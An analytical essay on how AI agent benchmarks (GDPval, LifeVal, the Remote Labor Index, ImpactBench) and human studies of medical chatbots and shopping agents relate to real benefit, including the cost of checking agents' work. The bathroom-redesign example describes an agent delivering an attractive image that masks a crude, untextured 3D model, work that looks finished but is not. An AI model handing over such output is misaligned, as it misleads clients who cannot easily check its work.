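The agent's running time hardly matters because she can do something else while it works. She saves 115 minutes, worth about $38. But if the errors she misses cost her an average of $770 in penalties or lost refunds, her expected loss is also about $38, which cancels out the savings.

The reviewer in GDPval's formula works in the occupation. In daily life, someone who knows enough about tax to spot a wrong deduction may not need much help with a tax return. Anyone can check in a minute that two concert tickets are for the right night and within the budget, but to check that an agent chose the best of 30 health plans, a person would have to repeat most of the comparison. Agents should therefore save people the most time on errands that are tedious to do but quick to check.

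Some mistakes are also hard to express in money. If a nursery form leaves out a child's nut allergy, the consequences could be far worse than a fine. Under the nursery rubric imagined earlier, the form would lose only two points out of ten for this mistake.

Yang and colleagues report how long LifeVal's attempts ran, what they cost and how they failed, but not how long a person would need to check the results, how serious the mistakes were, or whether the person would have noticed them. H is also missing from the calculation because there is no human baseline. The survey behind the $1.7 trillion figure avoided the problem of checking by asking people to imagine an assistant that never makes mistakes.

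The types of failure give some reason for concern. Failures involving incorrect information or recommendations varied least between models, and users are likely to have trouble noticing them. A user can tell that an agent failed to book an appointment because no confirmation arrives, but a poor insurance recommendation can look exactly like a good one.

OpenAI could measure much of this by timing the task writers as they check finished attempts, asking which attempts they would accept, and comparing their answers with the rubric scores. The writers know these errands unusually well, so other users would probably miss more mistakes.

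### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI based the Remote Labor Index on work that people had already sold. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, the time it took and the price. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

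Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects for which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had considered detailed rubrics, but found that work such as a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. LifeVal uses such rubrics, although this problem is probably less likely with a benefits form than with a logo.

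When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. GPT-5 has a rate of 1.67 percent on Scale AI's RLI leaderboard, or four projects out of 240. It won 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval.

This difference has more to do with the kind of work than with the scoring method, since both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans heavily toward multimedia because its evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. Models are generally weaker at multimedia. Scale AI found that 46 percent of failed projects were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete, with problems such as missing files or videos that were cut short.

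The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length may matter less than expected. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly on projects that took people longer. Agents can finish some long coding projects in minutes but still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

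Brand and Burnham point out that the agents initially had one hour per project and few of the relevant programs, which may have lowered the first results. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent after the developers gave the agents more time and better software, so these limits can't be the main reason for the gap.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave Fable 5 16.1 percent because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8 percent matches 38 of all 240 projects, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining 22.

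Fable 5's score is more than six times the best score at launch, but better models account for only part of the increase. The agents now get up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The spending limit per project has risen from $30 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the current best agents may do considerably better.

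At these prices, success on one project in six may not save a client money. If the projects Fable 5 completes are typical in price, trying it on every project avoids an average of

0.158 × $633 ≈ $100

in freelancers' fees. An attempt that used the full $150 would cost more than that, before anyone had spent time reviewing it. Cheaper models could change the result quickly, and a client who knows which projects suit an agent wouldn't try it on all of them.

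The Center for AI Safety also gives an example of failed work that looks convincing. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures based on a 3D model. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might well have accepted the work.

An automated grader had similar trouble. The center adjusted an AI judge until it matched people's verdicts on four earlier agents, then used it on two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, more than twice the human graders' rate. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. LifeVal's grader has an easier job because it checks separate criteria and can see what changed on the simulated sites.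 But OpenAI checked it against people only on attempts by GPT-5.5, and the center's result is a good reason to repeat the check with each new model.

Changes in the freelance market are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are evidently hiring people for different work, but this doesn't show whether the work they do with AI is any good.

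### Members of the public using medical chatbots

Freelance work tests what an agent can do without help, but a person who uses a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the answer and decide what to do about it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could do this with three models from 2024.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally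 would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one when talking to a participant | Chooses the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People got no benefit on these tasks from models that had done very well by themselves.

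Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, participants began by giving the model only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

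Participants also missed some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39 percent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

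Exam scores did not predict any of this. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent where the people using it scored below 20. When the researchers had AI models play the patients, the simulated patients got better results than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is a problem for any benchmark that uses simulated users in place of people.

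Nobody in Bean and colleagues' study was actually ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully than someone who had read about it. Newer models may also ask better questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, on judging how urgently patients need care. Five models averaged 63.6 percent in one format and 70.1 percent in another, so the format also affects the score. But the test included no human users, and most of the trouble in Bean and colleagues' study arose when people used the models.

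The kind of agent LifeVal tests might avoid some of these losses. It can read the person's old conversations, so it depends less on what they remember to mention, and it can book an appointment itself instead of just advising them to. But LifeVal's reviewers removed requests that left out essential information, and half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read began with such a request. LifeVal also ends when the agent finishes, before the person decides whether to trust the result.

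### Agents in shops

The best evidence about household agents would come from giving them to some families but not others and comparing how the families fared. No field study of this kind appears to have been published. The closest research is about shopping, and most of it consists of experiments.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which superficial cues easily swayed agents' choices between products. An agent that chooses well on a plain copy of a shopping website might therefore choose badly on a real one that a seller has designed to influence it.

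*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which agents negotiated with each other in consumer markets. Some agents overspent or made unreasonable deals. They also differed widely in how well they bargained, so a buyer with a weaker agent could pay more for the same product.

Another 2025 study in the summary found that AI assistants in live online shops increased sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that customers got products that suited them, which is closer to a real benefit than a benchmark score is. But the assistants worked for the sellers, and higher sales aren't necessarily good for customers.

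Researchers could track the outcomes of household errands, such as whether the benefits office accepted the application, whether the child was still at the nursery six months later, and whether the family had to correct its tax return. OpenAI could collect these results from users who agreed. A fair trial would also need a comparison group without the agent, since many families manage these errands well enough on their own.

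Until someone runs such a trial, the main evidence of benefit is that people use AI and say they value it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and cites the $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus as a sign of value. People know a lot about which tools make their lives easier, but they are less reliable judges of advice they can't check.

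### Learning and making one's own decisions

An AI can complete a task perfectly and still have effects that a test of task completion doesn't measure. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay may get a better essay but learn less from writing it.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions built the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* to test how AI affects people. Each of its 809 metrics describes a behavior that research or expert judgment has linked to people's wellbeing. Some of these behaviors are desirable, such as guiding a student toward their own solution, and others are undesirable. The researchers ran six simulated conversations per metric with each of ten models, for a total of 48,540, and an AI judge decided whether the behavior occurred.

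The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the relevant evaluations and avoided undesirable behavior in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 percent. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. A benchmark that rewards only helpful actions could therefore miss the larger differences between models.

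LifeVal rewards a model for doing the errand, which is what people want for many errands. Few parents, for example, want to get better at filling in enrolment forms. Doing the task for the user is less obviously right for education, which in OpenAI's survey includes research and homework for classes. A student who pays for help with homework may want it finished, but teachers set homework for students to do themselves. Someone planning meals for a parent with diabetes might also prefer to learn which foods are safe, so they can cook without asking each time.

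Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* raises a similar concern about GDPval. Junior lawyers learn by drafting memos, and if companies give the memos to AI, they may stop hiring the people who would have become experienced lawyers. In GDPval's formula, experienced people review the model's work.

ImpactBench measures how models behave toward simulated users and relies on other research for how that behavior affects people, so it doesn't measure any of these effects directly. A majority of human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, which supports its verdicts on the conversations. But Bean and colleagues' simulated patients behaved differently from real ones, and simulated students may too. To find out whether an assistant makes people less capable, researchers would have to test people who had used it for months.

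### Scores as early indicators

OpenAI can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that it built both benchmarks to show what models can do before people adopt them widely, not to measure welfare. A trial that followed families for a year would finish after several newer models had come out, while OpenAI can run LifeVal on a new model before releasing it. Despite its criticisms, Transformer also describes GDPval as a possible early warning of job losses.

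An early indicator has to rise and fall with the benefit, even if it doesn't measure the benefit directly. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness, mainly for people who delegate separate tasks and spend more of their own time planning and checking. That seems likely over several years, since models have improved on both benchmarks and some of that skill should carry over to ordinary work.

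It is much harder to tell from a score when the benefit will come and how large it will be. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's win rate on GDPval rose from 39 percent to at least 50 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate rose from 1.67 to 2.5 percent between the same two models, or from four projects to six. Using GDPval to predict the effect on freelance designers in 2025 would have led to a large overestimate.

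The formula for checking and redoing work also shows that a model's score can rise without saving people any time. When OpenAI's models improved from a 12.5 percent win rate to 28 percent, an expert who reviewed everything would still have saved no time, but each further point would have saved about four minutes per task. LifeVal must have a similar threshold for each kind of errand, perhaps very low for concert tickets and very high for tax returns. Nobody can say which thresholds GPT-6 Astra has passed until someone measures how long people take to check its work and how often they miss its mistakes.
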